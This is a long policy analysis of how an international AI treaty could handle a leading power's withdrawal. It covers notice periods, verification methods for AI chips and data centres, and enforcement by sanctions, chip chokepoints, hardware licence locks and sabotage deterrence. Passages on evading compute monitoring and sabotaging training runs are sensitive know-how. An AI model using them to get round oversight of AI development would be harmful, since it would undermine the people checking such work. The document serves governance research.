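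The silver clause worked because the other members held something the leaving state owed them for. In an AI treaty, the equivalent would be control over chips. MIRI's draft lists several options without adopting them. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or new chips could require regular approval from several states to keep working. The parties could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty.

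These measures would be stronger than a written duty because they would not depend on the leaving state's cooperation. But the United States has far more chips than China, so it would be putting more at risk. It would also have to trust that China would not use the switch during a dispute about something else, and that hackers would not find it. A leading power would accept such an arrangement only if it feared AI much more than it feared its rival.

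A clause can also extend a treaty's obligations beyond a state's exit. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws (Huikuri 2023). A cap that survived withdrawal in this way would be a very long notice period, and a state that had left in order to race would ignore it. Such clauses are better suited to obligations that are easier to keep, such as protecting secrets that a state learned as a member.

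### Releasing the other parties

A lawful withdrawal does not free the remaining members from the limits. Each has to give its own notice, so a member that hesitates stays bound for longer. Suppose the notice period is twelve months and China gives notice a month after the United States does. China then stays bound for a month after the United States has left, and it starts training a month late even though it was ready long before.

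The Washington Naval Treaty avoided this by ending for every party when one withdrew. That rule would be too broad for an AI treaty with many members, most of which would lose nothing by continuing. A better clause would let each party suspend the cap for itself when the leader's exit took effect, but remain a member and keep its other obligations. That option would also give the leader a reason to stay, as in the worked example with rivalry.

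A right to suspend on the day the leader gave notice would go too far. China could start training after six months while the United States was still bound for another six. This would put a leader that followed the rules at a disadvantage and tempt it to leave without notice. China might also start a race in response to a withdrawal that the United States later revoked.

If the leader breaks the limits during its notice period, it makes sense to let the other parties suspend their obligations immediately. The law on material breach probably allows this already, but the parties could spend months arguing over whether a breach had occurred. The treaty could shorten the argument by naming events that release the others at once, such as turning away inspectors or failing to account for a large number of chips.

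## Verification that continues after a party leaves

The other parties can respond to a breach or a sudden exit only if they find out about it. They usually do so through inspections and data exchanges, which depend on the consent of the observed state. Russia ended both under New START while still a party. A leading power that planned to race would have good reason to do the same, and the remaining parties would lose sight of its AI development just when they most needed to follow it.

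An AI treaty therefore needs some ways of checking on a party without its consent, and it needs to preserve what the other parties learned while they had that consent.

### Oversight in earlier treaties

Many arms control treaties never provided for verification, so none could continue after a party left. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which researches nuclear disarmament. Under the strictest agreements, an independent body can check what states declare. Others require states to report on themselves, or only let the parties raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, provides no oversight.

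Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Wan and colleagues think such agreements need "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", which the end of the Cold War brought about.

The study is a rough guide, since the researchers did it at a two-day event and weighted every agreement equally. It lists the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s as an example of independent inspection, although the United States and the Soviet Union checked those limits by satellite, without inspectors. That kind of verification is the most likely to survive a party's exit.

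### What each mechanism measures

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for checking compliance with an AI agreement. Companies and governments would declare which AI chips they own and what they use them for. Verifiers would check that the declared uses are accurate and permitted, and that there are no undeclared uses. The proposal covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, such as a frontier training run.

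Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle be sufficient alone, so the others would still work if one failed.

In one layer, AI chips would record which programs and data they processed and sign the record with a secret key, so that verifiers could tell whether anyone had altered it. Nvidia and other designers already build some of the necessary features into their chips, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand an attack by a determined state. Replacing four million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion.

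Two layers of verification use separate devices that engineers could add to existing chips. Network taps would copy samples of the data passing between chips, so that verifiers could compare them with the declared work. Sensors would measure quantities such as electricity use, from which verifiers could estimate how much computing the chips had done. Verifiers could also repeat random parts of a declared training run on their own computers. If the results matched, and the declared work accounted for nearly all the computing, little computing would be left for an undeclared run. Both layers need more research, and precise monitoring might take millions of devices.

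The remaining layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start these quickly, but nobody knows how reliably they would catch a violation. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Scher and Thiergart, similarly finds that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while the vast majority of other methods need years of research. One of the more promising methods would limit how fast data can move in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still run a model for customers but could not usefully join a large training run. The limit would take only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to keep watching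 the chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections "currently deployable" but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A stricter regime combining short-notice visits, hardware tests and constant monitoring is not yet feasible.

### Which mechanisms survive an exit

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by what they require: nothing from the suspected state, access to its sites, or rules on how manufacturers build chips. The table below shows whether each method still works after the observed state leaves the treaty.

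| Mechanism | What it measures | Readiness | After the state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | How many chips are there, and whether anyone has moved them | Usable now | Stops |
| Reporting by the chips | Which programs and data they processed | Basic versions exist, not yet secure against a state | Stops |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs research | Stops |
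| Sensors in data centres | How much computing the chips did | Needs research | Stops |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts fit the declarations | Usable now | Stops |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Possible soon | Stops unless the owner keeps cooperating |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever insiders know | Usable now | Continues, but weaker |
| Electricity records | How much power a site draws | Usable now for large sites | Depends on who holds the records |
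| Records of chip makers and sellers | How many chips a buyer received | Partly in place | Continues for foreign suppliers |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are, and their size | In use | Continues |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything | In use | Continues |

Intelligence gathering is the only one of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification that would survive a party's departure intact. Whistleblower programmes would survive in part. The departed state could forbid the regular private meetings between verifiers and staff that make these programmes more effective, but people could still leave the country and talk. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, requires parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. That obligation would still bind the other parties after the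 departed state's promise not to punish whistleblowers had lapsed.

Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods a state can use alone, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say in *How to Catch a GPU* that it requires help from the utility that supplies the power. Both can be right, because Wasil and colleagues include grid data that a state obtains by spying. Without spies, the remaining parties would have to estimate power use from satellite observations of heat and cooling equipment.

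Satellites could still monitor a state that had left the treaty, though perhaps less well. MIRI's draft copies a promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty not to interfere with other parties' national technical means, which include satellites, or deliberately hide things from them. A state that had left would no longer be bound by this promise, so it could lawfully conceal new sites.

Remote location checks depend on the cooperation of the chip's owner. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add this function by updating the chip's firmware, its built-in software. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks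 on advanced chips exported from the United States, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. A seller could make future deliveries conditional on the chips continuing to reply, even if the buyer's country had left a treaty. This would give the other parties no leverage over chips that American companies keep in the United States.

Chip makers' records have a similar bias. If China left, foreign companies would know how many chips they had sold to China but not how many China had made itself. If the United States left, Nvidia, the largest seller, would be based in the country that had left. Taiwan's TSMC could still count the chips it made for Nvidia but would not necessarily know who had bought them.

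### Seeing capacity but not use

Finding a leading power's data centres is the easier task. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They base this on a test in which a program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, so the threshold is uncertain. But the largest planned frontier data centres would draw about a hundred times as much power, and companies announce many of them.

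It is much harder to know what the chips are being used for. Satellites can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Even power sensors inside the building may not be enough to tell without access to the programs. Since a leading power could switch chips from serving customers to training, the remaining parties could know its training capacity almost exactly without knowing whether it had started training.

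Most of the published proposals are weak on verification that continues after a party leaves. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that they deal mainly with controlling chips in monitored facilities, which requires the party's consent, and less with finding chips elsewhere.

After a party leaves, only informants and intelligence agencies could reveal its training runs. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that defectors exposed the secret Soviet weapons programme. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors found it. But the first senior Soviet scientist to reveal the programme defected in 1989, fourteen years after the ban took effect, and an AI treaty would need much faster detection.

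Secrets may be harder to keep at an AI company than at a weapons laboratory. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and many others build and maintain the data centres. But the number of people who know about a training run will probably fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Relying on intelligence would also divide the remaining parties. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to check on China, and on China to check on the United States, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. That works less well after an American exit. Britain or Japan would have to decide whether to believe Chinese claims about secret American training, while the United States would have a motive to exaggerate Chinese cheating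 to justify having left. MIRI's draft encourages but does not require parties to help one another monitor non-parties. Requiring them to share evidence about a departed member would help the smaller parties judge such claims.

### A baseline count of chips

The parties could reduce this problem by collecting information before anyone leaves. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker proposed that states report the location, type and serial numbers of their advanced AI chips to an international organisation, along with the machines that make the chips. MIRI's draft would require a register of this kind within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, with updates at least every 90 days and two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips.

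Such declarations have precedents. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty supplied lists of their large warships, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their long-range weapons under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. When Russia stopped sharing data in 2023, American analysts still had the New START declarations from earlier years to compare with satellite images.

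Finding hidden chips would be hardest at the start. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners, and Epoch AI has located 15 per cent, though it looked only for large facilities. Once inspectors had confirmed a full register, verifiers would mainly need to track newly made chips.

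After an exit, the other parties could use the register to estimate the most computing power the departed state could have:

maximum chips = chips declared at exit + chips received since

If a state declared 10 million chips when it left and its suppliers delivered 3 million over the following year, the state could have at most 13 million. This estimate would become less certain as the state made its own chips or bought them from suppliers that kept no open records. The register would not show where the chips were after the state left, just as an old count of Iran's enriched uranium does not show where the uranium is now.

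The count would also help the others calculate breakout time. If chips train at half their top speed, as MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s would reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the cap at 10²⁷, which the same chips would reach in just under four months and a million H100s would reach in 12 days. A leading power has millions, so a count would mostly confirm that its breakout time was short. The count would be more useful for judging a smaller state, whose chips might need months or years to reach the higher cap.

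### Who should keep the records

MIRI's draft would give the United States and China everything the treaty body learned, without filtering. If the United States left, each would already have a copy of the other's register. Smaller members might have neither register, so they would depend on what the treaty body kept and was allowed to share.

The treaty should therefore specify that the body keeps a departed member's records and that the remaining parties may use them. This would be much easier to enforce than a promise by the departed state, because only the body would have to act. The body should also store the records outside the territory of the leading powers.

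A leading power might object that its rivals could use a list of its data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases. The state could instead deposit the detailed list under seal with the neutral body, and the other parties could open it only if the state gave notice of withdrawal or turned inspectors away. Inspectors would have to check the list before it was sealed, since otherwise a state could deposit a false one.

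Records of what the chips had done would be far more sensitive, because they could include a company's models and methods. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the monitoring devices off the internet so they cannot leak these secrets. But that leaves the records in the observed state's data centres, and verifiers would lose any they had not collected before being expelled. The devices could regularly release a short summary, such as the total amount of computing done, while the detailed data stayed on site. The remaining parties would then have an almost complete record up to the last day of access, without learning how any model worked.

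### Monitoring through the notice period

The treaty can require inspections to continue until a withdrawal takes effect. MIRI's draft lets any party request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council must approve the request by consensus, so the United States could veto inspections of its own undeclared sites, just as it could block a finding against its exit.

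A final count would also be useful, because with updates every 90 days, the latest register could be almost three months old on the day a state left. Drafters could require a fresh declaration in the last week of the notice period, and a visit to confirm it. If the state refused, the others could treat this as one of the events that release them from the cap.

Continued inspections would prevent some but not all of the harm from cheating. In the earlier example, the leader cheats from the day it gives notice. If China could suspend the cap as soon as it discovered the cheating, it would fall behind by the six months it needs to restart or the time it takes to find out, whichever is longer. If the cheating went unnoticed for ten months, for example, China would be ten months behind.

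Monitoring also affects how long the notice period can be. The four-month figure is based on the assumption that members cannot foresee an outsider's growth, but Finke accepts that large-scale monitoring of compute might let them do so. If sales records showed an outsider buying chips three months before it started building, members could give notice three months earlier, and a seven-month notice period would protect them as well as a four-month period does without the warning.

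### What verification cannot do

Verification can show that a state is cheating or preparing to leave, but it cannot make the state stay. The IAEA has some of the strongest inspection powers of any international body, yet it can only report what it finds to its members and the Security Council. In AI, the exception would be hardware that can halt training, which would enforce an agreement as well as verify compliance.

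Good information about a party that has left can still affect whether the others hold to the agreement. If China could see that the United States had left but was not building new data centres or buying more chips, it would have some reason to wait. Without that information, it would have to plan for the worst. A leading power would also expect to gain less from a secret training run if it thought others would detect it quickly.

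Satellites and informants may provide only unclear evidence, and deciding how to respond to it is the harder problem. Baker and colleagues list responses in order of severity: ask for an explanation, investigate the particular site, demand more intrusive checks, demand that the state pause some of its computers, and impose partial penalties. A state that has left can refuse all of these except the penalties.

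## Enforcement against the strongest party

Only other states can penalize a state that leaves a treaty, and they have mostly penalized weaker countries such as Iran and North Korea. If the United States left an AI agreement, the remaining parties would have the options below.

| Means | Who must act | What it costs them | Can the United States block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions | Nine Security Council members, without a veto | Lost trade | Yes, by veto |
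| Suspending obligations in return | Each remaining party | Whatever the obligation brought them | No, but it can ignore a small party |
| Trade restrictions | Most large markets | Lost imports and probable retaliation | No, but it can retaliate |
| Cutting off chip supplies | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Their main customer, and perhaps American protection | Partly, because it controls other steps |
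| Withholding licences that chips need to run | The governments that hold the keys | Little, once the chips have locks | Yes, by refusing the locks beforehand |
| Sabotage or force | In practice, China | A risk of war | No, but it can defend itself and strike back |
| Rules for countries that host data centres | The host countries | Lost investment | Partly, by building at home |
| American law | Congress, the president and the courts | Lost business for American companies | Yes, by repealing it or not enforcing it |

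### The Security Council and its veto

The UN Security Council can order sanctions that every UN member must apply. An order needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member. A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends ways to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council imposes sanctions, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

The United States has used its Security Council veto to resist a court ruling against it. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case. That October, eleven of the council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on it to comply, and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then made the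 same call but had no power to enforce it.

The Iran nuclear deal avoided the Security Council veto by making UN sanctions return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy this, but the Council would first have to adopt the arrangement, and the United States could veto that. The United States and China would each probably agree only if it expected the other to be the target.

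### Suspending obligations in return

When one party defected from an arms control treaty, the others usually responded by dropping the same limits. This does not deter a leading power that leaves a treaty in order to race, since it has already accepted that its rivals may race too. To deter it, the other parties would have to suspend something else it values.

If a state breaches a treaty, international law allows the states it has wronged to suspend other obligations towards it, such as trade concessions, if the response is proportionate, involves no force and aims to end the breach. A lawful withdrawal gives no such right, so the other parties could then withhold only what no treaty obliges them to provide.

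Two trade disputes show how much the size of the retaliating party matters. In 2003 the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs, and the EU threatened to tax about $2.2 billion of American goods, many from states that mattered in the coming presidential election. President Bush dropped the tariffs within a month, partly because of this threat and partly because American manufacturers that bought steel had been complaining. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2013 the WTO authorised it to suspend up to $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights. But Antigua's market was too small to put much pressure on the United States, which did not change its policy enough to satisfy Antigua.

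### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. Article 4 made staying out expensive by restricting trade with non-parties. Members could not import the chemicals from non-parties from 1990, or export to them from 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports from non-parties of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered extending the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided this was impractical.

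A non-party could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by proving that it observed the treaty's limits. The restrictions therefore targeted CFC production more than the refusal to join, which made them easier to defend under trade law.

Several conditions made these measures effective. The protocol could take effect only after states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the members' market was large from the start. The threat to exclude foreign CFCs was credible because doing so cost members little and protected their own manufacturers from unregulated competitors. Companies were developing substitutes, and after 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for them. Every UN member eventually joined, so the restrictions worked mainly as a threat.

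The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions never had to work against a leading power. The United States, which consumed more than a quarter of the world's CFCs, wanted the treaty and pressed for the restrictions during the negotiations. If the United States stayed outside an AI agreement, the equivalent restrictions would stop members from buying American AI services or selling chip-making equipment to American companies. Members' businesses would lose some of the best models, whereas refrigerator makers could soon buy a substitute for CFCs. The United States could also retaliate, as it threatened to do over shipping emissions.

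A version of the Montreal exemption would still be useful. Members could keep buying from any American company that let inspectors confirm it observed the cap. Companies would then have a commercial reason to comply even if their government had left the treaty, though the government could forbid them to admit inspectors.

### Chokepoints in chipmaking

A few suppliers outside the United States could in theory cut off most of its supply of new AI chips, but American companies control several steps in the same supply chain.

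| Step | Who holds it | American control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others | Nearly complete outside China |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA | Two are American, and the third has its base in the United States |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, with German optics | ASML makes the light source for its best machines in California |
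| Other factory machines | American and Japanese companies | Strong: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA |
| Silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | Mostly Japanese companies | Weak |
| Manufacture | TSMC in Taiwan | TSMC makes some AI chips in Arizona |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | One of three suppliers |

If the Netherlands stopped supplying American factories, the United States could withhold parts that ASML needs for all its machines. If Taiwan stopped supplying Nvidia, it would lose the American tools its own factories depend on. Either supplier would therefore damage its own industry almost as soon as it damaged the American one.

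The United States also claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology, and Congress is considering a wider claim. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip-making machines in China, which would put up to $9 billion in sales at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could weaken the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

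If the Dutch resist a measure against China partly because of the lost sales, they are even less likely to join an embargo against their American ally.

### China's rare-earth controls as a test

China can put pressure on the United States without a coalition. It refines about 85 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, missiles and jet engines, according to the American think tank FDD (2026). On 4 April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Car makers in the United States, Europe and Japan reported shortages within weeks, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, and the Trump administration negotiated a 90-day truce.

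The next round concerned American export controls directly. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms those companies own. According to CSIS, China replied ten days later with controls on five more metals and on foreign products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to pause both measures for a year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the two suspensions among many promises, including Chinese purchases of soybeans. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a note to clients from the law firm Wiley, describes the American suspension as in return for the Chinese one.

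China therefore got the United States to shelve a national security rule about six weeks after Washington announced it. Both governments have since extended their pauses to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Because the extensions last two months, China can renew its threat often.

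China also kept more of its leverage than the White House suggested. The White House said new general licences amounted to removing the controls China had imposed since 2023, but *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift, reports that the April 2025 licensing rules remain in force. Trade figures support this. China sent the United States 20 tons of yttrium, a metal that protects jet engines from heat, in February 2026, down from more than 66 tons in January 2025.

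The American concession was narrow, however. The United States kept its main controls on advanced chips and tightened some of them in November 2026, during the truce. China also weakens its rare earth leverage by using it, because this pushes the United States to develop other supplies. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion that the US government has committed to doing so. Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke* that American chip controls will outlast China's advantage in rare earths. That may be right, but in 2025 American mines met only a third of the country's demand, and China supplied 71 per cent of the imports. RSIS's *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026) finds that China adjusts its exports carefully and avoids steps it could not reverse, which helps preserve its leverage.

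The most encouraging part of this case for an AI treaty is how quickly the restrictions had an effect. Magnet shortages threatened factories within weeks, whereas an embargo on lithography machines would take years to reduce American computing power. But China won only the suspension of a rule on subsidiaries, and with an AI treaty it would be asking the United States to give up a lead that the American president considers vital. Restricting rare earths could make leaving the treaty costly and perhaps win time for talks, but it would probably not bring the United States back. China would also find it hard to recruit Japan, which it subjected to the same restrictions in 2026.

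### Chips that need several states' permission

Hardware locks could let the parties stop a defector's chips without a blockade or an attack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that work only while they hold a valid licence, an expiring coded message signed by an outside authority. The authority can stop the chips by not renewing the licence. A shutdown order would be less reliable, because the owner, who controls what reaches the chip, could block it.

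The authority could be a group of governments. If *n* governments hold keys and *m* of them must approve each renewal, then:

refusals needed to stop the chips = n − m + 1

If chips need approval from three of five governments to keep running, three governments must refuse in order to shut them down. The United States could leave the treaty and keep its chips running with its own approval and that of two loyal allies. If all five must approve, one refusal is enough, so China and the United States could each stop the other's chips during any dispute.

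The length of the licence matters too. If a million H100s need 12 days for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a departing state with a fresh 30-day licence could finish two such runs before its chips stopped. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests licensing a number of operations instead of a period of time. A budget of 10²⁰ operations per chip would run out in a little over a day at the same speed. But chips serving ordinary customers would need new licences about as often, and a fault in the licensing system could shut those services down.

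The technology for locking AI chips is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the most detailed design, in which thousands of separate security blocks spread across a chip each control a piece of its essential circuitry. Such chips would take years to design and make, and replacing existing chips would take longer. Nobody has worked out in detail how several governments would share control. Adding a secure processor to existing chips may be faster, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Locks that rely only on firmware would arrive sooner but be easier to break. A state that left the treaty would have the chips in its own buildings and could spend as long as it needed trying to break the locks.

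The harder, political objection is that whoever can switch off a country's chips gains power over its economy and armed forces. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware rules would spare manufacturers from meeting many national standards and give governments a more precise tool than an embargo. Those are good reasons for the United States to put locks on the chips it sells abroad, but it could do that without accepting locks on its own chips.

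*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes reducing the risk of going first by having the parties take turns locking a small part of their chips. A state would then have given up little if its rival stopped cooperating. This could persuade two states that both want the locks, but not a state that wants to keep the option of racing.

### Protective measures in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines ordinary penalties with a right to use force. A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. The United States could block all of this through its seat on the council.

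Under the draft treaty, the strongest party could not block "Protective Actions" against itself. Any party may take these actions, which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centres, if it has credible evidence that a state, inside the treaty or not, is building superintelligence or is about to. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort after sanctions. The acting state must say publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and other parties promise not to retaliate.

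The draft justifies this by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not one. Some governments accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack, but the case is much weaker for a training run that might produce a dangerous system months later. A state that had left would also no longer be bound by the promise not to retaliate, and its own armed forces would be under attack. MIRI's examples, such as the sanctions and strikes against Iran and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, involve targets much weaker than the United States, which took part in nearly all of those actions.

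### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of attack would restrain leading powers even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect no state to race for superintelligence, because its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals would do so because the project would threaten them whether the state controlled the system or lost control of it.

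The attacks would escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then spoil its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that was not enough, the state could openly attack a data centre's power and cooling, and finally use missiles or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think the target could do little to protect itself, since building data centres underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction. They propose making the arrangement safer by agreeing on the stages in advance, building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections so that rivals spare ordinary AI services, and installing joint off-switches.

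One of these proposals depends on states agreeing not to fortify their data centres, but this strategy is supposed to make that kind of promise unnecessary. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences in much the same way, until the United States wanted them and withdrew.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat to them. A rival might then fire on a data centre to uphold deterrence, risking nuclear war. A leading power's projects are the most likely to become this resistant, because it has the best AI for finding and fixing its own security flaws.

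Milder sabotage is less dangerous but may not deter. If the United States is seven months ahead and each successful attack sets it back two months, China would need four successes to erase the lead, and the United States would improve its defences after the first. Victims may also not notice covert sabotage, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues present this partly as an advantage, and it does lower the risk of retaliation, but an attack cannot deter a state that mistakes it for a software fault.

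*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Satellites cannot provide enough visibility for this, so China might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The threat of sabotage could still make an American government hesitate, and it requires nobody's consent, but it is too dangerous to be the main way to enforce a treaty.

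### Countries that host data centres

A state outside the agreement could also train its models in another country. American companies already build data centers abroad where electricity and funding are available, and in May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A treaty member that let an outside state train above the cap on its territory would be breaking the treaty on that state's behalf.

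Drafters can close this route for members by applying the cap to all computing on a party's territory, whoever owns it, and to its companies' computing abroad. MIRI's draft takes this approach to research by forbidding parties to fund, host or supply prohibited work, so that each state remains responsible when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

Hosts outside the treaty are harder to reach, and members can influence them mainly by controlling what they buy. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded, would have required licenses for chip exports worldwide and capped the computing power that many countries could import. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that chips sold outside an agreement should be able to prove that their users follow the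 agreement's rules. Members could also treat renting chips over the internet as an export, so that customers could not avoid the controls by using chips remotely.

These rules would restrict China more than the United States. Chinese companies rent chips abroad because they have too few at home, whereas American companies could bring most of their work back. American firms also design the chips, so the remaining parties could not run a licensing system like the Diffusion Rule without American help. A host that enforced the rules would lose investment and perhaps its access to American technology.

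### The leading power's own interest and laws

Outsiders can do little to force the United States to comply with a treaty, so the most dependable enforcement may come from within the country. The United States had little reason to defect from the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, because it expected to gain from the protocol's cuts even if no other country made them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would bring the country more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer, for about $21 billion in costs.

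Domestic law can also apply a treaty's limits before a state joins or after it leaves. In December 2020 Congress ordered large cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, but the Senate did not approve the matching amendment to the Montreal Protocol until September 2022. American chemical companies supported the law and the amendment because they had developed substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons.

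A statute is harder to abandon than a treaty. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without Congress, but only Congress can repeal a law. Congress can also restrict withdrawal, as it did in 2023, when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. No court has ruled on that restriction. An American AI law could cap training by American companies, require inspections and punish executives who broke it, and it would stay in force if a president left the treaty.

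A president might still refuse to enforce an AI law. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he negotiated a sale. An AI law could partly guard against this by letting private citizens or state governments sue companies that exceeded the cap.

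The deeper difficulty is that the United States has no figures for AI like those for ozone. Its government would have to believe that its own AI endangered Americans more than falling behind China would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that domestic regulation alone could control frontier AI for a time if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead. But a law that slowed only American companies would use up that lead. American law gives China no right to inspect American data centres, so without a treaty China would have little reason to trust such a law.
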